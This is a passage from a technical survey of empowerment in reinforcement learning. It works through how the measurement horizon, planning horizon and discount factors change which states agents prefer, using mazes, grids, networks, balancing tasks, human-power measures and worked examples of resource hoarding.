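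For unlimited episodes and λ = γ, this average is Schneider and colleagues' sum multiplied by the constant 1 − γ, which doesn't affect any ranking. Ji and colleagues' definition is different and needs its own calculation. At the hub, for discount factors up to about 0.8, an agent does best to pick one of the eight rooms at random and stay there, which gives 3γ bits. At the root of the tree, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, it does best to keep walking down, choosing at random at every junction. An observation at time t then reveals t two-way choices, or t bits, so the score is the average look-ahead, γ/(1 − γ). The two scores are equal at γ = 2/3.

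| γ | Hub, average of E_n | Tree, average of E_n | Hub, random-time definition | Tree, random-time definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.17 bits | 2.73 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.6 | 3.17 bits | 3.27 bits | 1.8 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 0.7 | 3.17 bits | 4.15 bits | 2.1 bits | 2.33 bits |

At γ = 0.6, the two versions of discounting rank different places as better. The ranking therefore depends on what the designer discounts as well as on the discount factor.

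Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in walled eight-by-eight grids. When the opening was in a corner, empowerment at γ = 0.5 was highest in the middle of each side. At γ = 0.95, it was highest at the opening, from which the agent can quickly reach either side.

Discounting removes reversals that depend only on whether the horizon n is odd or even. For example, if the agent has to move at every step, the ranking of the hub and its rooms flips with each step added to a fixed horizon. In the discounted sum, the hub scores 3 + 3λ² + 3λ⁴ + …, and a room scores λ times as much, 3λ + 3λ³ + 3λ⁵ + …, so the hub ranks first for every λ below 1. Reversals between options that are available soon and options that take longer still happen, but at some value of the discount factor λ instead of at some horizon length.

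### The planner's own horizon

An empowerment score describes one state. An agent that uses such scores also has to decide how many of the states along its path to take into account, and this is its planning horizon. The simplest agent has almost none. It compares its present state with the neighbouring ones and steps to whichever has the highest E_n. A planner instead chooses the path with the largest discounted sum

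E_n(s_0) + γE_n(s_1) + γ²E_n(s_2) + …

where s_0, s_1, s_2 … are the states it visits. Here γ belongs to the planner, and n still belongs to the measure.

In a constructed example, an agent stands on a landing and can always stay where it is. An office with two closets is on one side, and a passage three cells long on the other side leads to a hall with fourteen rooms. The agent can go through every door in both directions.

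| State | E_1 | E_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 2 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Landing | 1.58 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Passage, first cell | 1.58 bits | 3 bits |
| Passage, second cell | 1.58 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Passage, third cell | 1.58 bits | 4.25 bits |
| Hall | 4 bits | 4.17 bits |

With a measurement horizon of one step, the greedy agent enters the office, because 2 bits is more than 1.58. It then stays there, since every neighbouring state scores lower. A planner that uses the same E_1 values can accept three steps at 1.58 bits to collect 4 bits at every step after that. The states from the hall onward carry a share γ³ of the planner's total weight after the first move, so the hall is the better destination if 1.58(1 − γ³) + 4γ³ is more than 2, which holds for any γ above about 0.56. With the same E_1 values, the planner therefore goes to the office at a discount factor of 0.5 and to the hall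 at 0.9.

A longer measurement horizon also gets the agent out of the office, but to a different place. A greedy agent that uses E_3 walks into the passage and stops at the second cell, where it can reach 20 of the building's 22 cells within three steps. The patient planner with a one-step measure ends up in the hall, which has the most doors but only 18 cells within three steps.

Raising a planner's discount factor can't substitute for measuring empowerment over a longer horizon. At one step, every junction in the endless tree has 1.58 bits and the hub has 3.17, so a planner that adds up one-step values will prefer staying at the hub to walking down the tree, however large its discount factor is. The tree ranks first only if empowerment is measured over a longer horizon. A planner also can't use a saturated landscape to choose between paths, because every path through it has the same total.

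Both horizons also determine how much of the world the agent has to know. To score a path of T steps with n-step empowerment, it needs a model that covers states up to T + n steps away.

Schneider and colleagues distinguish their λ from the discount factor γ that reinforcement learning applies to future rewards. They use λ to score each state and γ to sum those scores over the agent's path. Researchers don't always vary the two horizons separately, though. Ji and colleagues list one discount factor for the measure and another for the agent that climbs the landscape, but set both to 0.95 in their open grid and 0.99 in the grid with the key. We therefore can't tell from the agent's decision to fetch the key which horizon was responsible.

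The two horizons can also belong to different agents. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, an assistant learns to help a simulated user in a grid world. The score of a state is the user's effective empowerment over H steps, and the assistant maximises a discounted sum of these scores over an episode. H sets how far ahead the user's influence is measured, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight the assistant gives to the user's influence later in the episode.

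### Separate discounts for the person and the helper

Heitzig and Potham propose a different measure of human power, in which these two roles have separate discount factors from the start. It begins with a set of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is at home. For every goal, the person's capability C in state s is

- C(s) = 1 if s already meets the goal;
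- C(s) = γ_h times the expected value of C in the next state if it doesn't, and 0 if the world has ended without the goal being met.

C is thus a discounted probability of success. A goal that the person is certain to attain in d steps counts as γ_h^d, even if, unlike in n-step empowerment, they only pass through it. The person's power is then

I(s) = log2 of the sum of C(s)^ζ over all possible goals

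The parameter ζ is greater than 1, so that one reliable goal counts for more than two doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2.

The factor γ_h can reverse rankings much as a measurement horizon does. Suppose a person can reliably reach any of 4 rooms in one step in one building, or any of 16 rooms in five steps in another. Each room is a possible goal, and being outside the rooms is another, which the person already meets. With ζ = 2, the powers are log2(1 + 4γ_h²) and log2(1 + 16γ_h^10). At γ_h = 0.7, the building with 4 rooms gives 1.57 bits and the one with 16 gives 0.54. At γ_h = 0.95, they give 2.20 and 3.40 bits. The ranking reverses at a γ_h of about 0.84.

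The result is in bits, but it isn't a channel capacity. The formula uses a model of what the person would do in pursuit of each goal, including their mistakes, and contains no mutual information or search for the best distribution over actions. If two buttons each produce the intended result nine times out of ten, the channel capacity is 0.53 bits. Ignoring the time discount, a person who always presses the right button has a power of 0.85 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.70 bits at ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice like this one, with a fully rational person and ζ = 1, their measure is never below the capacity. It can be lower if the model of the person includes bounded rationality.

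The second discount factor, γ_r, belongs to the AI system. After combining the power of everyone affected into a single value P(s), with extra weight on the people who have least, the system evaluates the future by

L(s_t) = −log2 E[(sum over u ≥ t of γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

E[…] is the expected value over possible futures. The positive parameters η and ρ set how averse the system is to variation in power over time and to uncertainty. Because the sum contains 2^(−ηP), moments when people have little power weigh heavily in it. A smaller sum means a higher L.

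In the simplest case there is one person, no uncertainty, and η = ρ = 1. Suppose the AI system must choose between two courses of action that each last three steps. The first gives the person 3 bits of power now and 1 bit at each of the next two steps, and the second gives 1 bit now and 3 bits at each of the next two. The discounted sums are 1/8 + γ_r/2 + γ_r²/2 and 1/2 + γ_r/8 + γ_r²/8, and the system prefers the smaller one. The sums are equal at γ_r ≈ 0.62, so the system favours power now below that value and power later above it.

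Setting one factor high doesn't make up for setting the other low. With a low γ_h and a high γ_r, an AI system would give weight to the person's power far into the future, but at each moment it would mostly count the goals the person could attain quickly from there. A plan that takes the person years would add little to the score until it was nearly complete.

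## Experiments that compare horizons for a single agent

Most experiments compute empowerment at a single horizon, so they can't show the effect of changing it. Schneider and colleagues compared several horizons in their grid world. Researchers have also changed only the horizon in at least four other worlds: a maze, an open grid with a box, a large network and a grid with a door. The balancing tasks in the lower half of the table each use one fixed horizon, but they show how short a horizon can be and still produce useful behaviour.

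| World | What the agent can do at each step | What it senses | Horizon | Does only the horizon change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of 10 × 10 cells | Move in four directions or stay | Its position | 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps | Yes |
| Open grid with a pushable box | Move in four directions or stay | Its position and the box's | 3, 5 and 7 steps | Yes |
| Network of 400,000 nodes | Follow a link | Its current node | 2 to 7 steps | Yes |
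| Walled grid of 8 × 8 cells | Move in four directions or stay | Its position | γ = 0.5 and 0.95 | Yes |
| Pole hinged to a cart | Push the cart left or right | The pole's angle | 10 actions | No |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | Apply one of five torques | Angle and angular speed | 3 actions | No |
| Bicycle | Shift weight, turn the handlebar or do nothing | Lean, handlebar angle and the speed of each | 3 actions | No |
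| Acrobot, a two-link gymnast on a bar | Apply one of two torques or a balancing action | Two joint angles and the speed of each | 5 actions | No |

### Four maps of one maze

Klyubin and colleagues computed the empowerment of every cell in the maze at four horizons. Moves always succeed unless a wall is in the way, so each value is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach.

| Horizon | Lowest and highest empowerment | Reachable cells | Difference |
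|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 and 2.32 bits | 2 and 5 | 1.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 1.58 and 3.70 bits | 3 and 13 | 2.12 bits |
| 5 steps | 3.46 and 5.52 bits | 11 and 46 | 2.06 bits |
| 10 steps | 4.50 and 6.41 bits | about 23 and 85 | 1.91 bits |

With a horizon of one step, a cell's score depends only on how many of its four sides are open. The hundred cells therefore have at most four different scores, and a crossing near the edge of the maze scores the same as one in the middle. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells from the best cell, as many as on open ground, so walls don't reduce the number of cells it can reach from there. With five steps, it can reach 46 cells from the best cell, compared with 61 on open ground.

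The difference between the best and worst cells is largest at two steps and shrinks slowly after that. It must reach zero by the 100-step horizon that Salge and colleagues describe, where all cells tie. The best cell at one horizon may not be the best at another, and the ranges alone don't show which cells changed places.

To find out which cells the longer horizons favour, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the average length of the shortest path from each cell to every other cell. A low average makes a cell a good starting point for an agent that might have to go anywhere. The map of average distances looks similar to the maps of multi-step empowerment. They plotted ten-step empowerment against average distance and described the two as "roughly anti-correlated", without giving a coefficient. Cells with high ten-step empowerment therefore tend to be central, though there are exceptions.

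A short derivation explains why the match is only rough. Let N be the number of cells in the maze and c_n the number within n steps of a starting cell s, including s itself. A cell at distance d is still out of reach at the d horizons 0, 1, …, d − 1. Adding up the cells that are out of reach at every horizon therefore counts each cell once for every step of its distance:

total distance from s = (N − c_0) + (N − c_1) + (N − c_2) + …

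Average distance depends on how many cells the agent can reach at every horizon, while n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number it can reach in n steps. A cell can therefore have the highest empowerment at one horizon without having the shortest average distance to the other cells.

This happens in a constructed example, a building with two rooms of three by three cells. A single door cell in the middle of the wall between them connects the rooms, making 19 cells in all.

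| Horizon | Cells reachable from the door | Cells reachable from a room's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 9 | 10 |
| 3 steps | 15 | 11 |
| 4 steps | 19 | 14 |
| 6 steps | 19 | 19 |

The door is closer to the other cells on average (2.67 steps) than a room's centre is (3.11 steps), but an agent that maximises one-step or two-step empowerment will choose the room's centre over the door. The ranking reverses at three steps. At five steps the cells next to the door tie with it, and at eight steps all 19 cells tie.

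Jung and colleagues write that an agent maximising empowerment in a maze places itself approximately where the expected distance to an unknown goal is smallest. In this building, the agent reliably does so only at horizons of three and four steps. At shorter horizons it prefers a worse place, and at longer ones it has no reason to choose the door over every other cell.

### A box beyond the horizon

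In *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a measure from network analysis. A state's closeness centrality is the number of other states divided by the sum of the distances to them, so it is high for states that are close to the rest. Calculating it requires a map of the whole world, while calculating n-step empowerment requires knowing only what lies within n steps.

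One of their two worlds was the open grid with a pushable box. They turned it into a network in which each node combines the agent's position with the box's, and each link is an action. Because the grid is infinite, they included only the 419,121 states an agent could reach within 30 actions if it started on top of the box. Cutting the world off at 20 or 25 actions gave centrality values almost proportional to those from the 30-action version, so the cut-off probably didn't determine the result.

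They then put the box at the centre and calculated three-step, five-step and seven-step empowerment for each position of the agent. Where the box was within reach, empowerment rose as the agent got closer to it and agreed well with centrality. Where the box was out of reach, empowerment stayed at its open-ground value (4.64 bits at three steps, 5.93 at five and 6.82 at seven), although centrality kept changing with distance.

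When an agent is six steps from the box and its horizon is three or five steps, no neighbouring cell offers an improvement in empowerment that would lead it towards the box. At a horizon of seven steps, the agent can reach the box and push it, so its empowerment is above the open-ground value. The longer horizon gives the agent a reason to approach the box by breaking a tie between directions, rather than by reversing a ranking.

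If the horizon is too short, empowerment can also fail to distinguish a useful object from an obstacle. Klyubin and colleagues had earlier compared the pushable box with one that the agent couldn't move. At five steps, the pushable box raised empowerment nearby, while the fixed box lowered it to as little as 5.86 bits by blocking the agent's way. More than five cells from either box, empowerment was the same as on open ground, so an agent there couldn't use it to tell whether the box ahead would add options or remove them.

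### A network where everything is close

For their other world, Anthony and colleagues built a network of 400,000 nodes in which, as in many real networks, a few nodes have a great many links and most have few. They started with three connected nodes and added the rest one at a time, linking each to three existing nodes. Nodes with more links were more likely to be chosen. For each horizon n from two to seven steps, they calculated a node's empowerment by counting all nodes within n links of it, which amounts to assuming that the agent can wait at a node.

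Among the most central nodes, the correlation between empowerment and centrality was strong at a horizon of two steps, stronger at three, and weaker at longer horizons. Empowerment in this network cannot exceed log2 400,000, or 18.6 bits, and central nodes approach that limit first because they are closest to everything else. Their empowerment then levels off while that of less central nodes catches up. An agent with too long a horizon would therefore lose the ability to pick out the best places while it could still avoid the worst ones.

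Comparing this network with the maze shows that the number of states is a poor guide to how long a horizon should be. The maze has only 100 cells, but even from the best cell, an agent cannot reach 15 of them within ten steps. The network has 4,000 times as many states, but its well-connected nodes provide shortcuts between almost all of them, and a horizon of seven steps or fewer is enough to make many scores nearly equal.

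Anthony and colleagues suggest that an agent in an unknown world should start with the lowest possible n and increase it only if it finds no differences between states. They hypothesise that each world has a value of n that balances the two problems. Their rule would get an agent out of the flat area around the box. But in the constructed two-room building, the agent would stop at one step, because cells already differ at that horizon, and would prefer a room's centre to the door. Differences at a short horizon may not persist at a longer one.

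### Two rooms and a door

Ji and colleagues found that the point of highest empowerment in a walled grid moves to a door as the horizon grows. Their agent moves without errors in an eight-by-eight grid, where the walls leave a narrow door between two sides. They measured discounted empowerment with average look-aheads of one step (γ = 0.5) and 19 steps (γ = 0.95).

At γ = 0.5, empowerment was high at a central door in one map and at the centres of the two sides of the room in the other. At γ = 0.95, it was high at the door in both maps. The maps show empowerment itself, with no planner involved, so the measure's discount factor must account for the shift. They separate the measure's horizon from the planner's more clearly than the key experiment, which used the same discount factor for both.

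Ji and colleagues attribute the shift to the time an agent saves when it commits to a skill. From the door, one skill leads quickly into the left side and another into the right. An agent deep inside one room must walk to the door before it can do anything on the other side. With a short horizon, most observations come before it gets there, so the freedom to move around the room counts for more.

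The values behind these maps are lower bounds. An exact calculation would have to consider every extreme point of the set of outcomes that the agent's behaviour can produce, and there can be as many of these points as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For an open grid of this size with five actions, that limit is 5^64, or about 5 × 10^44. Ji and colleagues instead drew 500 random reward functions for each starting cell, found the best behaviour for each function, and used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to choose how often the agent should use each behaviour.

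This search could distort the ranking if it missed more of the useful behaviours in some cells than in others. But the shift is unlikely to come from the approximation alone, because the constructed two-room building has the same pattern at fixed horizons, where an exact count is possible.

### Balancing with a short look-ahead

In the 2008 paper *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a pole hinged to a cart. Each action pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons for 0.06 seconds, so a horizon of ten actions lasts 0.6 seconds and allows 1,024 sequences. At the end of a sequence, the agent senses only the pole's angle, which the researchers divided into 101 intervals.

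If the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest when it is upright. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment drops to zero, because the pole falls whatever the agent does and ends up in the same position. Klyubin and colleagues had the agent compare the states its two possible pushes would lead to and choose the one with higher ten-step empowerment. The agent balanced the pole this way without being instructed to.

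A pole that leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, because its motion allowed a slightly greater variety of angles ten actions later. But the agent couldn't reach those states through its own actions, so the states with the highest empowerment can be ones an agent never enters. Researchers could only find them by setting the pole's starting angle and speed by hand.

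Klyubin and colleagues didn't vary the horizon, but the drop to zero depends on the horizon being long enough for the consequences of the fall to show up. Pushes on the cart still affect the pole's angle while it is falling. If the horizon ended before the pole landed, and the sensor were precise enough, the agent would appear to have influence over a pole that it could no longer save.

Jung and colleagues extended this approach to three further tasks. In one, a pendulum starts hanging straight down, and its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Each action lasts 0.2 seconds, so three-step empowerment looks 0.6 seconds ahead. An agent that always moved towards the highest three-step empowerment swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. It behaved nearly the same as a controller that Jung and colleagues had optimised to raise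 the pendulum as quickly as possible.

On the simulated bicycle, the agent could shift the rider's weight or turn the handlebar. After a fall, its actions had no effect, so empowerment was zero. By maximizing three-step empowerment, the agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and speeds. In many of the cases where it failed, no sequence of actions could have prevented the fall.

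The acrobot was harder to control. It hangs from a bar and can apply force only at its hips, and the usual aim is to swing up into a handstand and stay there. Jung and colleagues used five-step empowerment and gave the agent a special balancing action that they derived from a conventional controller for the handstand. This action was useful only very near the handstand, so the agent still had to swing itself up, but its success at staying there can't be credited to empowerment alone.

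These results suggest that short horizons can be enough, but they don't measure how short a horizon can be. Jung and colleagues write that they "informally determined" the minimum look-ahead that achieved the desired effect in each task, and they don't report how the agent behaved at shorter or longer horizons. The step size, the noise and the available actions also differed between tasks, so the increase from three steps for the pendulum to five for the acrobot doesn't isolate the effect of task difficulty.

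Jung and colleagues attribute the success of short horizons to the smoothness of these physical systems. Moving a little closer to a state with many options usually increases empowerment a little, so the agent can reach that state through a series of small increases, even when it lies beyond the horizon. Empowerment also suits these tasks because they all involve staying away from a state in which the agent has little or no influence. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment would fail if the task were to hold the pendulum at an arbitrary slanted angle.

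They contrast smooth systems with worlds that have gateways, which are places that give access to new options. One example is a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off, and each move has a 20 percent chance of going in a random direction. It senses its own location, the passenger's location and the destination.

At a horizon of three steps, empowerment rises where a passenger is waiting and in cells up to two steps away. From two steps away, the taxi can make two moves and pick up the passenger with its third action, but from three steps away it would arrive with no action left. As with the box, an agent further away has no rise in empowerment to follow. Jung and colleagues note that empowerment typically detects such gateways only within the action horizon.

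### Evolving a sensor for a fixed horizon

The horizon can also affect which body suits an agent best. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues used four-step empowerment to guide the simulated evolution of a sensor. The agent lived on an infinite grid around a source whose signal weakened with distance, and it could move in four directions or stay. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent and reported which of them received the strongest signal. The fitness score was empowerment minus a small penalty for each detector.

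The agent's starting distance from the source varied from 0 to 20 cells, while the horizon stayed fixed. Up to a distance of 11 cells, the best evolved sensors were compact clusters that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells on, they were arcs that showed only the direction of the source, a change that evolution produced without any instruction to do so.

In four steps, the agent can end up in any of 41 cells, but a sensor with 20 detectors can give only 20 different readings. The fitness score therefore favours sensors that divide up those 41 cells well. With a longer horizon, the agent could end up in a wider area, and a different arrangement of detectors might divide it better. The experiment doesn't show whether the switch would still occur at 12 cells.

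### Elapsed time and the number of choices

A horizon's step count doesn't always show how much time it covers. On the bicycle, Jung and colleagues held each action constant for four simulation steps, so a three-action horizon covered 12 simulation steps. Choosing a new action at every simulation step would have raised the number of possible sequences from 125 to about 244 million. For the acrobot, a five-action horizon covered 20 simulation steps, with 243 possible sequences instead of about 3.5 billion.

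Holding actions for longer extends the look-ahead without giving the agent more choices. The bicycle's empowerment can't exceed log2 125, or 6.97 bits, however long the agent holds each action. Adding a fourth action would extend the look-ahead and also raise that limit to 9.29 bits. Two experiments can therefore cover the same amount of time but measure empowerment over different numbers of possible action sequences.

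In the extreme case, the agent makes a single choice and observes the result after a delay. Suppose an agent on an open grid can move in four directions or stay. If it chooses one action and then waits for four steps, it could be in any of 5 cells, which gives 2.32 bits. If it chooses all five actions, it could be in any of 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Only the second value is five-step empowerment, although both are measured after five steps.

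The two measures also respond differently to longer horizons. If the agent senses the complete state and follows a fixed rule after its one choice, the information about that choice cannot increase as the delay grows. Waiting preserves the information, while moving at random gradually erases it. With n free actions, each additional step also gives the agent another chance to influence the outcome, so empowerment can rise.

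Limited sensors can delay when an agent's influence becomes measurable. For example, an agent that lights a long fuse but can sense only the explosion has no measurable influence until the fuse burns down. A measure of a single action's influence can then be zero at short delays and positive at longer ones. An experiment that finds the best delay for a single action doesn't establish the best n for n-step empowerment, or vice versa.

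In continuous worlds, a longer horizon can spread the outcomes of different action sequences further apart, so a fixed amount of noise hides fewer of the differences between them. Jung and colleagues had no general method for setting the horizon, step size and noise together, and chose them by trial and error. Even an experiment that changed only the horizon would therefore have to be run at several noise levels to check whether its result held.

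### Worlds with known rules

In all four worlds where only the horizon changes, the calculation uses the exact rules of movement. Moves have predictable results, the agent senses its complete state, and nothing else in the world acts. These simplifications make the comparisons good tests of how the horizon affects empowerment. For example, when the empowerment peak in the walled grid moves to the door, the cause cannot be a change in the agent's knowledge, sensors or abilities.

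But the same simplifications exclude much of what makes looking ahead difficult. Klyubin and colleagues mention that a predator in the maze would break the link between empowerment and average distance, because an agent that has been eaten has no influence, but they did not test this. A predator would also make the effects of a long action sequence much harder to predict, because its movements could depend on the agent's.

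Jung and colleagues tested an agent that had to learn the rules of its environment, but only on the pendulum and only with a three-step horizon. The agent built a statistical model from the movements it observed and updated the model after every ten new observations. The researchers raised the empowerment estimate where the model's predictions were uncertain, so that the agent would explore. The agent reached the upright region after about 250 observations, and its behaviour settled within three episodes of 500 steps.

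RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that received an explicit reward for raising the pendulum, needed 23 episodes with the coarsest division of the state space and 165 with the finest. It eventually outperformed the empowerment agent on that reward. The comparison shows that empowerment with a short horizon can work with a learned model, but the empowerment agent's speed came partly from not having to learn a reward.

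The agent predicted three steps ahead by treating its best guess for each step as certain and using it to predict the next. Jung and colleagues note that this tends to underestimate the uncertainty, but they considered the error negligible because the horizon was short. At a longer horizon, the ignored uncertainty would accumulate. The model could then predict clearly different outcomes for two action sequences that the agent couldn't tell apart by their results, and so overestimate empowerment. A state could rank first at a long horizon only because the model underestimated the uncertainty about what would happen there.

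## When a long horizon favours stockpiling resources

In the worlds where researchers have compared horizons, the agent uses nothing up. For example, it can cross the same maze any number of times. But using money, fuel or building material now leaves less for later, so the horizon can determine whether an agent that maximises empowerment ever uses them.

A resource adds empowerment only if the agent can use it, within the horizon, to reach distinguishable states that it couldn't otherwise reach. A train ticket for next month adds nothing at a one-week horizon, and a banknote that nobody accepts adds nothing at any horizon. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) builds a condition of this kind into the measure. Each action has a cost and each state has a budget, and "feasible empowerment" is the channel capacity over only those action sequences whose total cost fits the starting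 state's budget.

### Coins and a workshop

In a constructed example, an agent holds c coins and can't earn more during the n steps. At each step it may spend one coin to write a permanent 0 or 1 on a tape, or wait. Each symbol takes one coin and one step, so the agent can write at most m symbols, where m is the smaller of c and n. It can add any string of up to m symbols, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^m = 2^(m+1) − 1 possible final states.

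A second agent has no coins but can switch a machine to any of four settings in one step. It can reach four states at every horizon, so its empowerment is always 2 bits.

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 coins | 1.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 5 coins | 1.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 3.91 bits | 5.98 bits | 5.98 bits |
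| 10 coins | 1.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 3.91 bits | 5.98 bits | 11.00 bits |
| Workshop | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

At a horizon of one step, the workshop ranks above any number of coins, and ten coins rank no higher than one. At two steps, two or more coins rank above the workshop, but a single coin never does at any horizon.

The table also shows when the agent will spend its coins. Suppose it has eight coins and a horizon of five steps, and chooses at random between equally good actions. Writing a symbol leaves it with seven coins, which are still enough for five steps, so its empowerment doesn't fall and it may write. The same is true at seven coins and at six. At five coins, writing another symbol would lower its empowerment from 5.98 to 4.95 bits, so it waits. The horizon moves forward with the agent, so it faces the same loss at every later step and never spends its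 last five coins. An agent with a horizon of n steps keeps n coins in reserve this way, so doubling the horizon doubles the reserve.

### Holding options and using them

The agent keeps its coins because potential empowerment, the influence it could have, counts every string it could write, and writing one symbol rules out all the strings that begin differently. An agent that maximises effective empowerment, the influence its actual behaviour has, spends most of its coins instead. With five coins and five steps, it picks one of the 63 possible strings at random and writes it, which uses 4.1 coins on average. Both kinds of empowerment have the same maximum here, 5.98 bits, but the agent that keeps its coins reaches it without writing anything.

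Ji and colleagues give the example of two hikers on a mountain, one who stays at the peak and one who sets off down the trails. Height in this example works somewhat like a stock of coins. The mountain is easier to descend than to climb, so an agent at the top can quickly trade height for many different positions, but regaining that height takes effort.

In an open five-by-five grid, the trained agent moved to the centre. In the grid with the key, which was the same size, it first went four cells up the hallway to fetch the key, then carried it back to the centre.

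This experiment shows an agent acquiring a resource, but it doesn't test whether the agent would save one. The key can open the closed cells any number of times, so opening a cell doesn't use it up. Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment only at a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an average look-ahead of 99 steps. Fetching the key and returning takes about seven actions, so the result doesn't show how short the horizon would have to be for the agent to leave the key where it was.

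For a resource that the agent uses up, a longer horizon can prevent a useful purchase. In another constructed example, an agent has one coin and can buy only the workshop, which starts at its first setting.

| | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the coin | 2 states, 1 bit | 5 states, 2.32 bits |
| Owning the workshop | 4 states, 2 bits | 4 states, 2 bits |

With a horizon of one step, the agent buys the workshop, because owning it gives immediate access to four settings. With a horizon of two steps, an agent that still has the coin can either buy the workshop and choose any setting or keep the coin, so it can reach one more state than an owner can. The comparison is the same each time the agent looks ahead, so it never buys.

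If the agent could sell the workshop back for a coin in one step, it would have five possible states at either horizon once it owned the workshop. Buying would then raise its empowerment at the one-step horizon and leave it unchanged at the two-step horizon. A long horizon discourages the purchase only when the agent can't undo it.

### An agent that moves blocks

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) studied an agent in a three-dimensional grid inspired by Minecraft and partly filled with blocks of earth. Each turn, the agent chose one of twelve actions, which included moving, picking up or placing a block, and destroying the block it carried. It could carry only one block at a time.

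The agent always looked 15 steps ahead. For each action it could take next, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the different locations where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count. Because the count included only locations, a block could raise it only by changing where the agent could go.

In the first experiment, the researchers placed agents with three different bodies in identical worlds. Each world was three cells wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five layers. Each agent took 1,000 actions.

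- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up earth and built staircases with it. Its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which it mostly stayed at the top.
- A flying agent usually dug down and destroyed the blocks it removed, because earth only got in its way.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed on the surface and left the world almost unchanged.

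All three agents had the same horizon and the same earth around them, but only the climbing agent could use the earth to make new places to stand. Whether the earth was a resource or an obstacle therefore depended on the agent's body.

The agent that couldn't climb behaved most like the agent with the coins. It avoided digging down because it couldn't get back up. But Salge and colleagues note that its empowerment score was higher than the nine surface cells alone would give, because the score included all the places it could have reached by digging but was never going to visit.

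One suggested remedy, "sustainable empowerment", counts only states from which the agent could return to where it started. That would remove the unreachable depths from the score. In the coin example, however, the agent can't return from any state in which it has written something, so even a thousand coins would be worth 0 bits. The agent would have no reason to hoard coins, but the score would no longer reflect their usefulness.

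In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the agent started on the smaller side. It took a block from near the lava, placed it on the stream and crossed. Salge and colleagues explain that each step raised the agent's empowerment at the time. Picking up the block gave the agent more options, and so did placing it. The agent thus held a resource and then used it, without planning to build a bridge.

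The agent loses little by placing a block in this world, because it can usually pick the block up again. It also gains from building a bridge or staircase, which shortens its routes and brings more locations within 15 steps. Similarly, the agent with one coin buys the workshop at a horizon of one step because owning it saves a step.

The random sampling may also weaken any incentive to save resources. With twelve actions there are about 15 million billion sequences of 15 actions, and the agent tries 1,000 of them. If a stored resource is useful only when the agent begins with five particular actions in a row, the sample has about a 0.4 percent chance of including that use. Salge and colleagues note that the agent may miss states that only a few sequences reach, so its horizon varies somewhat. In their third experiment, lava spread over the surface every five turns. The agents hardly reacted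 until the lava began to block their movements, and those that then built a dam used blocks they had mostly placed by accident.

No published experiment appears to show that hoarding increases with n. The block-moving agent had a fixed horizon and could carry only one block, and the agent with the key had nothing to use up. The claim that a longer horizon leads to larger reserves therefore rests on derivations like the one for the coins. To test it, researchers could give an agent more of a consumable resource than it can spend within the longest horizon, vary only n, and record how much the agent leaves unspent.

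### Limits on the incentive to hoard

The agent in the coin example has no use for more than n coins, but discounting removes that limit. If an agent averages E_n over all horizons with weights (1 − γ)γ^(n−1), every coin has some value, because some of the weight always falls on horizons long enough to use it. The c-th coin adds about γ^(c−1) bits, so the tenth coin adds 0.63 bits at γ = 0.95 and only 0.002 bits at γ = 0.5. Even 0.002 bits is enough to stop an agent from spending the coin if nothing else in its objective favours spending.

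Resources that spoil are worth less to hold. Suppose all coins expire after two more steps. The agent can then write at most two symbols, so holding five coins gives it 2.81 bits of empowerment at any horizon of two or more steps. As long as it has at least as many coins as steps before they expire, writing a symbol is no better or worse than waiting, because its options shrink equally either way. An agent that maximises potential empowerment would likewise be indifferent between eating food and letting it rot, unless eating gave it more options later.

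The agent also has less reason to hold something it can get back within the horizon. For example, suppose the tape has room for only five symbols and the agent can use a step to earn a coin instead of writing. At the end, it observes only the tape.

| Horizon n | Five coins at the start | No coins at the start | Advantage of having the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
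| 3 | 3.91 bits | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 5.98 bits | 2.81 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 8 | 5.98 bits | 4.95 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 10 | 5.98 bits | 5.98 bits | 0 bits |

With a horizon of ten steps, an agent that starts with nothing has time to earn five coins and fill the tape, so it has as much empowerment as an agent that starts with five. Holding the coins is therefore most valuable at a horizon of five steps and has no value by ten. If the agent couldn't earn coins, holding five would be worth 5.98 bits at every horizon of five steps or more.

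At a horizon of ten steps, the agent no longer hoards its coins and is indifferent to losing them all, because it can replace them. It still won't write anything on the tape, because there are only five blank spaces and the agent can't erase what it writes.

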